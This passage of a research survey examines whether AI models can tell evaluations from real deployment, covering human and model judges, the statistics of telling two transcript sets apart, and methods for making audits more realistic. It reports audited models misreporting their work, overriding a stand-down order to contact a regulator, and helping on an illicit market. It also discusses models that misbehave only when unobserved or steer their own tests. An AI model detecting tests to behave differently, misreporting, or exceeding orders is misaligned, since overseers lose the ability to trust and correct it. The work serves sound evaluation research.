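If neither the team nor the classifier can tell the environments apart, that is some evidence that a model of similar ability couldn't either. This inference assumes that the team is at least as able as the model at this task and that the proxy environments resemble the ones the model would face. The method is meant for models up to roughly the level of human experts, and its proponents don't expect it to work for models far beyond that. The proposal describes an experiment but reports no results.

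### Are people as good at this as models?

Very few studies have asked people to sort AI transcripts into evaluation and deployment. The main figure comes from the 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, where people reached an AUC of about 0.92 and the best models about 0.83, according to Devbunova's summary. That supports the proposal, but models have since improved. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.89 in Li and colleagues' tests, though on a different set of transcripts. Even in 2025, the best model reached 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, which are closer to what the human team would explore.

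People also disagree about what looks real. The interim report *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* used the average of three researchers' ratings of 198 samples as the ground truth, though those ratings often conflicted. Because the researchers' own ratings set the standard, the study can't show how accurate the researchers were. Ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated with the researchers' average at about 0.6 on chats and 0.8 on agent transcripts, but with each other at about 0.9. The report takes these correlations as a sign that models and people have similar ideas of realism, though the two models were evidently closer to each other than to the people.

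*GRADUS* (2026) reports a similar problem with benchmark tasks. Annotators agreed 59% of the time on whether an airline task was realistic and 73% of the time on whether a retail task was. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.40 for airline tasks and 0.60 for retail tasks. They agreed much more often on whether the tasks were correct (81% and 100%). In a third domain they agreed on realism every time, so the difficulty of judging realism depends on the material.

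There is more evidence on the narrower question of whether people can tell a real user from a simulated one. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, had a language model play the user in re-created coding sessions. Four annotators saw pairs of sessions and chose the one they thought had a real user. In 312 judgements, they picked the simulated user 46% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 40.5% to 51.6%. Wu and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell the difference. However, the interval is also consistent with people being right almost 60% of the time, and one of the four annotators could have been good at it despite the average.

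A stronger judge might do better with these sessions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) compared several simulators and found that the one from SWE-Together tended to give passive replies throughout a session. The model judge in *SWE-WhatIf*, GPT-6 Luna, scored 44 percentage points away from chance on whole sessions with a simpler simulator that worked from a stated goal.

How well people can tell real users from simulated ones depends greatly on the simulator. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators picked out the real user more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model simulated the other. Fine-tuning a simulator reduced this to 61.8%, and the full training method reduced it to 49.5%. The weaker simulators were easier to spot partly because they wrote too neatly and made almost none of the mistakes people make.

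*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) directly compared people with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at identifying real users' replies, using 50 users from Reddit and 50 from a chat dataset. In most conditions, the model was at least as accurate as a majority vote of people. The comparison left out cases in which the model gave a neutral score, which probably makes it look more accurate than it was. Still, if a mid-2026 team can't count on beating a model at spotting fake users, it can't safely assume it would beat one at spotting fake environments.

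The main concern in the proposal is that language models can infer a surprising amount about a text's origin from small details of wording. People can't, and they can't safely ask the untrusted model for help, because it might withhold what it notices. Fine-tuning a classifier on the team's sessions is meant to make up for this. It probably does for interpreting evidence the team has already collected, but it comes too late to influence what the team looks for. A model that noticed something odd about an email could follow it up immediately, for example by checking the sender's other messages, while a person who noticed nothing would move on, and the record would contain nothing for the classifier to find. The proposal acknowledges this gap, which seems to be the most serious objection.

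### Does the proxy resemble the real comparison?

People have knowledge and senses that a model lacks. They notice how long a reply takes, so they might recognise a simulated user who always answers within a few seconds. They may know that the company stopped using a software package yesterday, which a model trained months earlier could not know. They also remember previous sessions.

Most of these differences make the test stricter than it needs to be. The team might reject an evaluation that would have fooled the model, but a pass is still evidence that the evaluation would fool it. Time may not be much of a difference, since a model can often check a system clock or the timestamps in a log.

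Researchers can reduce the team's advantages by adding a minimum delay to every reply and keeping the software up to date. They can also have the team explain its reasoning to a judge, who tells it to ignore evidence that the model couldn't have used. This is only a partial fix, because a person who has seen the outdated package can't forget it, and nobody can tell a fine-tuned classifier to disregard one clue.

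A difference that favours the model is more dangerous, because the team could miss a clue that the model would find. A model can read thousands of files in the time a person takes to read a few. The proxy evaluation might also leave out a feature of the real evaluation that people find hard to use. If the flaw is in that feature, the result will be falsely reassuring.

The other obstacle is the amount of expert time needed. The team needs experts in whatever work the environment simulates, and each judgement requires a full session of exploration. If a session took one hour, matching the 312 judgements in Wu and colleagues' study would take 312 hours, and the result would still be uncertain by more than five percentage points either way.

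The proposal therefore suggests starting with cheaper checks. A classifier that sees only the opening prompts is completely safe and can catch obviously artificial tests. The next step is to let a model that is already in public use explore both environments. The proposal calls this check fairly weak because released models probably don't try very hard to work out where they are, but researchers could instruct one to try. If any of these judges can tell the environments apart on held-out kinds of evaluation, researchers don't need to pay for the human team until the clues that judge found have been fixed.

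## Computing distinguishability and its uncertainty

Accuracies, win rates and AUCs all measure how well a judge separates two sets of transcripts. To compare results across studies, researchers need to know how to convert one measure into another, what they can infer about the transcripts from each, and how much of a result could be due to chance.

### Accuracy, AUC and d-prime

Suppose that in a forced-choice test the judge gives each of the two transcripts a suspicion score, names the higher-scoring one as the evaluation, and guesses if they tie. Its accuracy over many pairs then equals its AUC.

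The invented ratings tabulated earlier show why the area under the ROC curve equals the forced-choice accuracy. With the five deployment ratings as thresholds, the hit rates are 40%, 80%, 80%, 100% and 100%. Each deployment transcript takes up a fifth of the width of the ROC plot, so the area under the curve is the average of those hit rates, 0.80. Each hit rate is also the share of pairs with that deployment transcript in which the evaluation transcript is rated higher, so their average is the forced-choice accuracy. Vision scientists rely on the same equality. In *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses*, the observer compares two neural responses instead of two ratings.

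The realism win rate of 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues report corresponds to an accuracy of 67.2%.

The equality fails if the judge doesn't compare scores. In the check of order effects, for example, Sonnet 4.5's ratings had an AUC of 1, but it got only 55–72% of the pairs right.

When a judge gives only yes-or-no answers, d-prime (d′) is meant to separate its ability from its caution:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

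Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the judge's scores for both kinds of transcript follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The difference between one random score from each set then averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2. The judge gets the pair right when that difference is above zero, so

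AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. *Forgetting in visual working memory* uses a more general version that doesn't require equal widths, but it needs confidence ratings.

The choice of formula can change how far apart two readers appear. In the breast ultrasound study by Xu and colleagues, one junior reader caught 59.0% of the synthetic images with 48.2% false alarms, and one senior reader caught 22.6% with 8.0%. Their published AUCs, 0.55 and 0.57, match a common shortcut for yes-or-no labels, which is half of (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate). Their d′ values, which assume normal curves, are 0.27 and 0.65, corresponding to AUCs of 0.58 and 0.68. The senior reader may have been clearly better but very cautious about calling an image synthetic. Yes-or-no labels can't settle this, because they don't show whether the normal curves fit.

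### Total variation distance

Unlike these numbers, which all describe a judge, total variation distance (δ) describes the two sets of transcripts themselves. It is the largest difference between the probability of any one event in evaluation and its probability in deployment. For example, if 30% of evaluation transcripts and 10% of deployment transcripts mention a company that does not exist, δ is at least 0.2. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) describes δ as the fraction of one distribution that would have to change for it to match the other.

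The judge calling a transcript an evaluation is also an event. Its probability is the hit rate among evaluation transcripts and the false-alarm rate among deployment transcripts, so the two rates can differ by at most δ. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) uses this limit to argue that detectors of AI-written essays must get worse as AI writing gets closer to human writing.

The best possible judge would score each transcript by the ratio of its probabilities in the two sets. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) explains that no other judge's ROC curve rises above this judge's. The best judge's AUC lies between two limits that depend only on δ.

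The upper limit follows because the hit rate can't exceed 1 or the false-alarm rate plus δ, whichever is smaller. When plotted, the maximum hit rate rises from δ to 1 as the false-alarm rate goes from 0 to 1 − δ, then stays at 1. The area under the sloping part is (1 − δ)(1 + δ)/2 and the area under the flat part is δ, which add up to 1/2 + δ − δ²/2. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that this limit holds for any detector and any two distributions.

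For the lower limit, the best judge's curve has to reach a point where the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by exactly δ. The curve is also concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points, as *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) shows. It therefore lies on or above the straight lines from that point to the two corners of the plot. Those lines form a triangle with the diagonal, and the triangle's area is δ/2. Adding the 1/2 below the diagonal gives the full result:

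1/2 + δ/2 ≤ AUC of the best judge ≤ 1/2 + δ − δ²/2

| δ | Lowest AUC of the best judge | Highest AUC of the best judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.549 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.950 | 0.995 |

Where the AUC falls in this range depends on the kind of clue. Suppose 20% of evaluations contain something that never occurs in deployment, and the transcripts are otherwise alike. The judge is certain in 20% of pairs and guesses in the rest, which gives an AUC of 0.60. Now suppose 20% of deployment transcripts also contain something that never occurs in an evaluation. The judge guesses only in the 64% of pairs where both clues are absent, and the AUC is 0.68. In both cases δ is 0.2.

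*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) treats the upper limit on AUC as the value the best detector will reach. For a δ of 0.1, it gives an AUC of 0.6. That is right for some pairs of distributions, but for others the best detector reaches only 0.55.

### A judge sets only a floor

Nobody can build the best possible judge, because nobody knows the probability of every transcript. An actual judge can do no better, so its accuracy in forced choice, A, gives a minimum for δ. Rearranging the upper limit gives

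δ ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − A))

Kissane and colleagues' judge had an accuracy of 67.2%, so the lower bound on δ is 1 − √0.656, or about 0.19. Li and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a δ of at least 0.53 between their two samples. Neither figure accounts for sampling error.

δ is at least as large as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and this difference often gives a higher floor for δ than the AUC does. The best reader in the ultrasound study caught 68.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the real ones, so δ is at least 0.55. The same reader's AUC of 0.77 would imply only that δ is at least about 0.33.

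Michel and Näf show how to account for chance by subtracting a margin from that gap. For 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors. With 500 images of each kind, this reader's standard error is 0.026, so the lower bound is about 0.51. For the radiologists in the low-dose CT study, the gap was 0.9 percentage points, which is less than the margin, so the lower bound is zero.

A floor of zero doesn't mean that δ is small. If every evaluation contained a pattern that no real conversation has, δ would be 1, but judges who didn't know the pattern would still score 50%. Measuring δ directly is nearly impossible, because there are far too many possible texts to count how often each occurs. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* tried to estimate δ between GPT-2's output and human web text by replacing every token with one of five group labels and comparing the sequences of labels.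 Merging tokens can hide a difference but can't create one, so apart from sampling error, this estimate is also a floor.

### Scores below 50% and averages near it

A forced-choice accuracy well below 50% shows a difference, just as the mammogram AUC of 0.33 does, because reversing the answers gives a judge that is usually right.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found a case like this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It picked ordinary audits as more realistic than deployment transcripts in 66% of pairs, and in 83% after the auditor began revising each message eleven times in response to criticism. Its accuracy as a judge therefore fell from 34% to 17%, but with its answers reversed, accuracy would have risen from 66% to 83%. The floor on δ rose from 0.18 to 0.42. It would be a mistake to read the higher realism figure as progress, because the revised audits looked more real to Haiku than real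 use did, and that is a difference it could recognise.

Researchers should therefore report the distance from 50% in either direction. Because this distance is never negative, they also have to allow for how much of it guessing alone would produce. A judge who guesses on 100 pairs will land about four points from 50% on average, so a reversed score of 54% from a sample that small is not evidence that the judge can tell tests from real use.

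An average accuracy of 50% can also hide transcripts that a judge always catches. Suppose a judge recognises 20 of 100 audits every time and chooses wrongly in 62.5% of the pairs containing the other 80. Its overall accuracy is 50%, yet a fifth of the audits are useless against a model with the same ability. Calculating a win rate for each audit and publishing the distribution would reveal this.

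Michel and Näf give a subtler example. They generated 10,000 items from each of two sources that were identical except that 1% of the items in the second came from somewhere else. A classifier with the usual cutoff of 0.5 flagged 4,879 items from the first source and 4,850 from the second, which is no better than chance (p = 0.65). With a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 13 from the first and 75 from the second (p = 0.0009). Accuracy was within half a percentage point of 50% at both cutoffs.

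The rare items can also be on the deployment side. If 2% of real conversations contain a clue that no evaluation has, and nothing else differs, the best possible AUC is 0.51. A model that misbehaves only when it is certain nobody is testing it could still misbehave in those 2%.

### The uncertainty of an accuracy

The four radiologists who tried to tell real low-dose CT scans from simulated ones got 323 of 640 labels right, or 50.5%. If the labels are independent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/640), about 2.0 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 46.6% to 54.3%.

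That formula depends on a normal approximation, which works badly for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. Suppose an audit method wins 1 of 50 pairs. The formula gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%, even though a win rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which Ahlqvist and colleagues use for proportions, gives 0.4% to 10.5%.

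A more serious problem is that the 640 labels aren't independent. Muenzel and colleagues had four readers label the same 160 images, and they got 75, 77, 83 and 88 right. If the aim is to predict how other radiologists would do, the sample size is four. An interval based on the spread between those four scores runs from 44.6% to 56.3%.

Labels also cluster by image when some images fool every reader and others fool none. With four labels per image and a correlation r between any two of them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 3r. At r = 1, the 640 labels would contain as much information as 160 independent ones, and the interval would run from 42.7% to 58.2%. In this study the readers hardly agreed with one another, so clustering by image barely changes the interval.

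Radiology has methods that account for variation between readers and between cases at the same time. *Bone Suppression Increases the Visibility of Invasive Pulmonary Aspergillosis in Chest Radiographs* uses this approach to compare two kinds of x-ray image. The approach also suits AI transcripts, with models as the readers and transcripts as the cases.

Win rates need it more than most results, because each transcript appears in many pairs. If Kissane and colleagues' 1,250 pairs, from 50 audits and 25 real transcripts, were independent, the 67.2% would be accurate to within 2.6 points. A better approximation of the variance is

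a²/50 + b²/25 + c²/1,250

where a is how much the judge's accuracy varies between audits, b is how much it varies between real transcripts, and c is the variation left over. Suppose a is 25 points and b is 20. The margin is then about 11 points instead of 2.6, and nearly all of it comes from the first two terms. Judging the same pairs again would barely reduce it, while collecting more real transcripts would. A researcher can get a similar answer without a formula by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new sets of audits and real transcripts from the existing ones, with replacement, and recalculating the win rate each time.

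Data can also cluster by source. Li and colleagues found that 11.25% of the variation in judges' scores came from which model had written the deployment transcript. If that figure is taken as the correlation between transcripts by the same model, a sample of 300 transcripts, 50 from each of six models, would give about as much information as 46 independent ones for predicting how a judge would do on a seventh model's transcripts.

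Reporting the best of several results tends to overstate it, and confidence intervals don't account for this bias. Ahlqvist and colleagues let an auditor try several versions of an audit and picked the one with the highest win rate. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, that version won 25.8% of the comparisons used to pick it but only 17.6% of those held back. With Opus 4.8, it won 4.6% and 1.6%. An ordinary audit won 2.0%, so the apparent improvement over it was almost entirely luck.

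### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Muenzel and colleagues report that their radiologists did not do significantly better than chance. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, warn that a result like this may mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find one.

*Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero. Researchers can instead choose an equivalence margin, the deviation from chance that they consider too small to matter, and test whether the data rule out anything larger. With a margin of five percentage points, they run two one-sided tests, one for whether accuracy is above 45% and one for whether it is below 55%. The two sets count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. Using a 5% error rate for each test is the same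 as checking that a 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

For the CT scans, the 90% interval is 47.2% to 53.7% if all the labels are independent, and 46.1% to 54.8% if it is based on the four readers' scores. Both intervals pass with a margin of five points, but only the first passes with a margin of four. A researcher who chose the margin or the method after seeing the data could get either answer, so the plan should specify both.

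Describing accuracy as "near chance" can also leave the choice of margin unstated. Souly and colleagues describe their models' accuracy on matched coding tasks this way, but the best model's 62% would not count as near chance under any margin smaller than 12 points.

The opposite mistake is to treat any statistically significant difference as important. Two samples rarely come from exactly the same distribution, as Michel and Näf note, so a good enough classifier with enough data will almost always find a difference. For example, an accuracy of 50.5% over a million independent pairs is highly significant but would still pass an equivalence test with a margin of one percentage point.

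Passing an equivalence test shows only that the tested judge's accuracy is close to 50%, not that δ is small, so the test is most convincing with the strongest judge available. The acceptable margin depends on how much a model could change its behaviour within it.

### How many pairs are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a judge whose true accuracy differs from 50% by d, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

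n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/d²

independent pairs. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an accuracy of 51%, d is 0.01 and n is 19,600.

The table compares this with the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of passing an equivalence test with the same margin, if the true accuracy is exactly 50%.

| Deviation or margin | Pairs to detect the deviation | Pairs to show equivalence within the margin |
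|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 21,400 |
| 2 points | 4,900 | 5,400 |
| 5 points | 780 | 860 |
| 10 points | 200 | 210 |

Detecting a deviation half as large takes four times as many pairs. Assuming independence, the 640 labels in the CT study were enough to detect a deviation of about 5.5 points, and the 312 human judgements in *SWE-Together* were enough to detect one of about 8 points.

Model judges can easily produce 19,600 judgements, but finding 19,600 separate real transcripts is much harder. A study could get that many judgements by comparing each of 140 audits with each of 140 real transcripts. Each transcript would then appear in 140 comparisons, and this clustering would make the result much less precise than the table shows for that number. Most teams can realistically expect a margin of five or ten points rather than one.

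### How weak clues add up

A long agent run gives a model many chances to notice clues that it is being tested. Suppose each step contains a clue so weak that d′ is 0.07, which gives an AUC of about 0.52 for a single step. If a judge adds up its scores over n independent steps, the difference between the average totals for tests and real use grows by a factor of n, while the standard deviation of the totals grows by only √n. d′ is therefore multiplied by √n. After 100 steps, d′ is 0.7 and the AUC is 0.69. After 400 steps, d′ is 1.4 and the AUC is 0.84.

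A study of single messages therefore can't show that a long audit is realistic. An AUC of 0.52 would pass most equivalence tests, and detecting it reliably would take several thousand pairs. The difference in length may help explain why simulated opening messages came close to passing as real in Kissane and colleagues' companion study while full conversations didn't. Ahlqvist and colleagues likewise suggest that length could explain the low win rates of some of their audits, which were three to five times as long as the ordinary ones.

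Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues analyzed the same effect in AI-written text, where a detector might see many posts from one account. They estimate that the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the difference between the distributions of human and AI text, so halving δ quadruples the number needed. They conclude that detection is always possible with enough samples unless the two distributions are identical.

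Rare but decisive clues add up faster than faint ones. Suppose 1% of simulated steps contain something impossible, such as a file that changes size without anyone editing it, and real steps never do. The AUC for one step is 0.505, lower than in the first example. But at least one of 100 independent simulated steps will contain such an error 63% of the time, which raises the AUC to 0.82.

Real steps are correlated, though. If an auditor always writes error messages in the same slightly wrong style, the tenth message adds little information beyond the first. When the random part of the scores has a correlation of 0.05 between steps, 100 steps with a d′ of 0.07 each raise the AUC only to 0.58, and more steps cannot raise it above 0.59. The estimate of 0.69 is therefore closer to a worst case for passive reading. A model that checks its surroundings could do better, since it can choose steps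 likely to be informative.

### How often a suspicion is right

Unlike d′ and the AUC, the fraction of a model's suspicions of being tested that are correct depends heavily on how common tests are.

Suppose a model flags 99% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are tests, and the model flags 99 of them. It also flags about 5,395 of the 99,900 real ones, so about 2% of its 5,494 flags are right. If half of all conversations were tests, 95% of its flags would be right. With tests at one in 1,000, the model would have to flag less than 0.1% of real conversations for at least half of its flags to be right.

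The relevant proportion is the share of tests among conversations of the same kind. Tests may be one in 1,000 of a model's conversations overall, but they could be most of the conversations in which somebody tells the model that a newer version is about to replace it.

The 2% is not reassuring, because the model can still be almost certain that a conversation is real when it has no suspicion. In the same example, it fails to flag 1 test and about 94,505 real conversations. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, however weakly, would behave well in 99% of the tests and give up misbehaving in only 5.4% of real conversations.

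## Making invented scenarios more realistic, and what changed

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried two ways of making tests more realistic so that models would be less likely to recognise them. The first was a filter, a model that checks each message from the auditor and requests a rewrite if it seems implausible. The second was to edit the seed instructions, the short descriptions that tell the auditor what to test. Anthropic's staff added specific names and places so that the auditor had less to invent, removed wording that implied nobody was supervising, and moved opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation.

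On Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated awareness by a median of 37.2%, the edits alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Judging from the transcripts, this seems to have been because the opportunity now came late and among mundane material, and some models missed it. A more realistic test can therefore give different results even if the model's beliefs about being tested haven't changed.

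### Letting the target criticise the auditor

Anthropic's filter applies fixed instructions about what looks real. Ahlqvist and colleagues wanted to rely on the target's own judgment instead, so their method, critique refinement, uses copies of the target in two roles.

The auditor drafts its next action, such as a user message or the result of a command. One copy of the target reads the conversation so far and the draft, and explains how to make the draft look more like deployment. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks whichever version looks more like deployment. That version goes into the next round. The second copy has to answer immediately without reasoning, because the researchers wanted to catch the small clues that make a model suspicious without being prompted.

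In the main version, the auditor puts four drafts through two rounds of criticism each, and the four results compete in a knockout tournament. The target being tested sees only the winner, and the auditor continues without any record of the rejected drafts.

Ahlqvist and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor to run audits from 149 seed instructions on four targets, with up to 30 auditor turns per audit. Each target then compared its own audits with 40 real transcripts, half of them Claude Code sessions and half WildChat conversations involving misuse or vulnerable users.

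| Target | Realism win rate, ordinary audits | Realism win rate, refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four improved, but none came close to 50%. Opus 4.8 still picked out the audit 93% of the time. For that model, the lower bound on the total variation distance between audits and real transcripts fell from 0.80 to 0.63.

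Stated awareness fell too. To check the model judges, one researcher rated 65 transcripts by hand, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Among 52 pairs of audits with the same target and seed instruction, the target stated less awareness in the refined audit in 31 pairs, more in 4, and the same amount in 17. The researcher rated only transcripts that a model judge had already flagged, and the comparison counts the rest as unaware.

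A fall in stated awareness can greatly exaggerate the improvement in realism. In an earlier version of the experiment, with eleven rounds of criticism, Opus 4.7's stated awareness fell from 19% to under 1%, but it still identified the audit in 89% of pairs, down from 97%.

Repeatedly criticising and revising one draft worked much better than writing many drafts. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, sixteen rounds of criticism raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while picking the best of up to eight uncriticised drafts barely raised it. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each criticism gives the auditor a specific flaw to fix, whereas a new draft comes from the same auditor with the same tendencies.

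The extra computing could instead be used for longer audits. With a similar amount of computing, the auditor could take 235 turns, spread over several branches, instead of 30. The most realistic branches still won much less often than refined audits (17.6% against 27.8% for Sonnet 4.6, on comparisons not used to choose the branch). But the branches with the worst behaviour were more concerning than the refined audits. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible in models that rarely game tests, and refinement if gaming is a concern.

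### Putting the target in a real coding tool

A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, such as Claude Code. AISI's case study used an imitation harness. Ahlqvist and colleagues' second method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target model inside the real harness and intercepts the traffic between the two. The target gets the same system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders as in ordinary use, but the auditor still invents the user and the results of commands.

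They tested DISH on 12 coding scenarios and a rephrased version of each. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Gemini in Google's Gemini CLI. The last column of the table shows how often the target preferred a DISH audit to an ordinary one when it compared the two directly.

| Target | Ordinary audits against real transcripts | DISH audits against real transcripts | DISH audits against ordinary audits |
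|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% | 69% |

GPT-5.5 clearly found the DISH audits more realistic than ordinary ones, but it could still tell them from real use 97% of the time. One kind of audit can therefore seem much more realistic than another in a direct comparison, yet be almost as easy for the model to recognise as a test. When audits were compared with real transcripts, only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant.

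DISH combined with four rounds of criticism gave the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The two methods probably fix different flaws, since DISH replaces the invented software around the target and criticism improves what the auditor writes. DISH alone didn't reduce stated awareness, but adding criticism lowered Opus 4.7's average awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

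The methods did not combine reliably on AISI-style re-creations of ordinary tasks. DISH's gain for Gemini 3.5 Flash disappeared when the researchers removed the system prompts, tool definitions and reminders before judging, although most of the other gains remained. That real harness text is still useful because a target would also see it in deployment, but it had not made the rest of Gemini's audits more convincing.

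### Win rates that contradict each other

The re-created tasks also showed that the realism win rate can rank two kinds of audit differently depending on what they are compared with. Ahlqvist and colleagues repeated the experiment on Opus 4.7 with five combinations of auditor and instructions. Against the real transcripts, ordinary audits won 15.8% of the time and DISH audits 13.6%, so the ordinary audits looked slightly more realistic. But when Opus 4.7 compared the two directly, it picked the DISH audit as more realistic 59.2% of the time.

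A consistent judge could produce both of these averages. DISH could be much worse than ordinary audits on a few tasks and slightly better on most, though still not good enough to beat a real transcript.

The researchers therefore looked for contradictions within single tasks and found 13 in 250 comparisons. In all 13, Opus 4.7 preferred the real transcript to the DISH audit and the DISH audit to the ordinary one, whichever transcript came first. It should then have preferred the real transcript to the ordinary audit even more clearly, but its answer for that pair changed with the order.

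A measure like this is non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C without A reliably beating C. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that transcripts may be realistic in different ways, so the judge may attend to different features in each comparison, such as the tool definitions in one pair and the user's wording in another. Noise is another possibility, since each contradiction depends on only six answers and the judge split two of them by position.

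Either way, evaluators shouldn't choose between methods only by comparing the methods' audits with each other. Comparing the audits with real transcripts comes closer to answering the evaluators' question.

### Optimising a test against its own judge

Critique refinement uses the target model's judgments both to shape every message and to score the result. The auditor could therefore adapt to one judge's quirks without making its audits any more like real deployment. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose refined audits over real transcripts 83% of the time, which is a clear warning of this problem.

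Ahlqvist and colleagues checked for this by swapping judges on the coding scenarios, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and vice versa. Criticism and DISH each still beat ordinary audits, and the combination still came first, though the win rates and the order of the individual methods changed. This is good evidence that the gains do not come only from one model's quirks. However, the two models might share preferences, and the check didn't cover the wider set of 149 scenarios.

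Evaluators can also overfit to the real transcripts. The copies of the target that chose between drafts didn't see the transcripts used for the final score, which reduces this risk. But the researchers had compared several wordings of the selection prompt partly by their win rates against the same 20 WildChat conversations they used later. The wordings performed about equally well, so this probably made little difference. Overfitting could matter a lot when there are more options to choose from, as it did when the researchers picked the most realistic branch of each long audit.

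A safer procedure is to set aside some real transcripts and at least one judge, preferably from another company, before development starts, and to use neither until the method is final. If the judge is a trained classifier, the evaluators should also train a new one on the refined audits, because the old one may detect only flaws that refinement has removed, and the refined audits may contain new flaws.

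Having the target help write its own test creates another problem, which held-out judges do not solve. To pass, the target could steer the auditor away from situations in which it would misbehave, or suggest a detail that would later identify the test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no reasoning of this kind. They didn't investigate the risk further, because they expect such collusion to be discoverable in current and near-future models. Another model could act as the critic instead, though it might not notice everything that looks fake to the target.

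### Drifting away from the intended test

Removing the danger from a dangerous scenario is an easy way to make it more realistic. To detect this, Ahlqvist and colleagues had model judges score, from 0 to 1, how faithfully each audit carried out its seed instruction. Refinement lowered the score for all four targets, modestly for three of them and from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 was the target, critic and selector in its own audits. The researchers replaced it with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time on the ten scenarios most prone to drift, and adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. GPT-5.5 mentioned the specific goal of the test in about 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its advice often made the audit more ordinary without preserving what the audit was supposed to test. Opus 4.8 also refused more often to give advice on high-stakes actions, which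 made the scenario somewhat less realistic but kept it intact.

Drift does not explain most of the improvement in realism. Win rates still rose for every target when Ahlqvist and colleagues looked only at seed instructions where adherence fell by at most half a point on a ten-point scale. Evaluators should still report adherence next to the win rate, because an audit that never reaches the dangerous moment could look completely realistic and be useless.

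### What the refined audits elicited

The refined audits produced more concerning behaviour from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and less from GPT-5.5. Refinement changed much more than the tests' realism, so these results don't establish that the first three had been hiding misbehaviour when they recognised a test. For the three targets that Ahlqvist and colleagues analysed in detail (all but Gemini), the refined audits made harmful intentions less explicit, put less pressure on the target, and took longer to reach the point. The share of Opus 4.8's audits that used all 30 turns rose from 6% to 46%.

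One scenario makes the target a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the system prompt is explicit about this, the user asks directly for help buying MDMA, and every target refuses. In the refined version, the system prompt reads like instructions for a normal online shop and the user sounds like a customer worried about scams. Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before realising it should have refused. Across all of Sonnet 4.6's audits, the number that scored high for going along with a legitimate-looking request rose from 4 to 19.

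Some of Opus 4.8's new problems were of this kind, but it also misreported its own work more often. In one audit, it told a director that it had sent a notice to two people, though it had no email tool and had only written a file. The ordinary audits were usually too short and had too few tools for this to happen.

In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 had mostly failed in the opposite way, by taking drastic actions that nobody had requested. In one, it monitors emissions at a power station and discovers that managers are about to send false figures to the regulator. It alerts the regulator despite an order to stand down. In the refined audit, no false report is about to go out, nobody orders it to stand down, and the plant manager is available. GPT-5.5 raises one alert through the approved channel. The comparison doesn't show how it would have behaved if the refined audit had included the same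 emergency.

The scoring rules may also explain some of the increases. The judges' instructions cap the concern score at 4 out of 10 for anything a target does after saying it thinks the scenario is role-play. If refinement stops the target from saying so, the same behaviour can receive a higher score. This can't explain GPT-5.5's decrease, and Ahlqvist and colleagues don't report how much it contributed to the other results.

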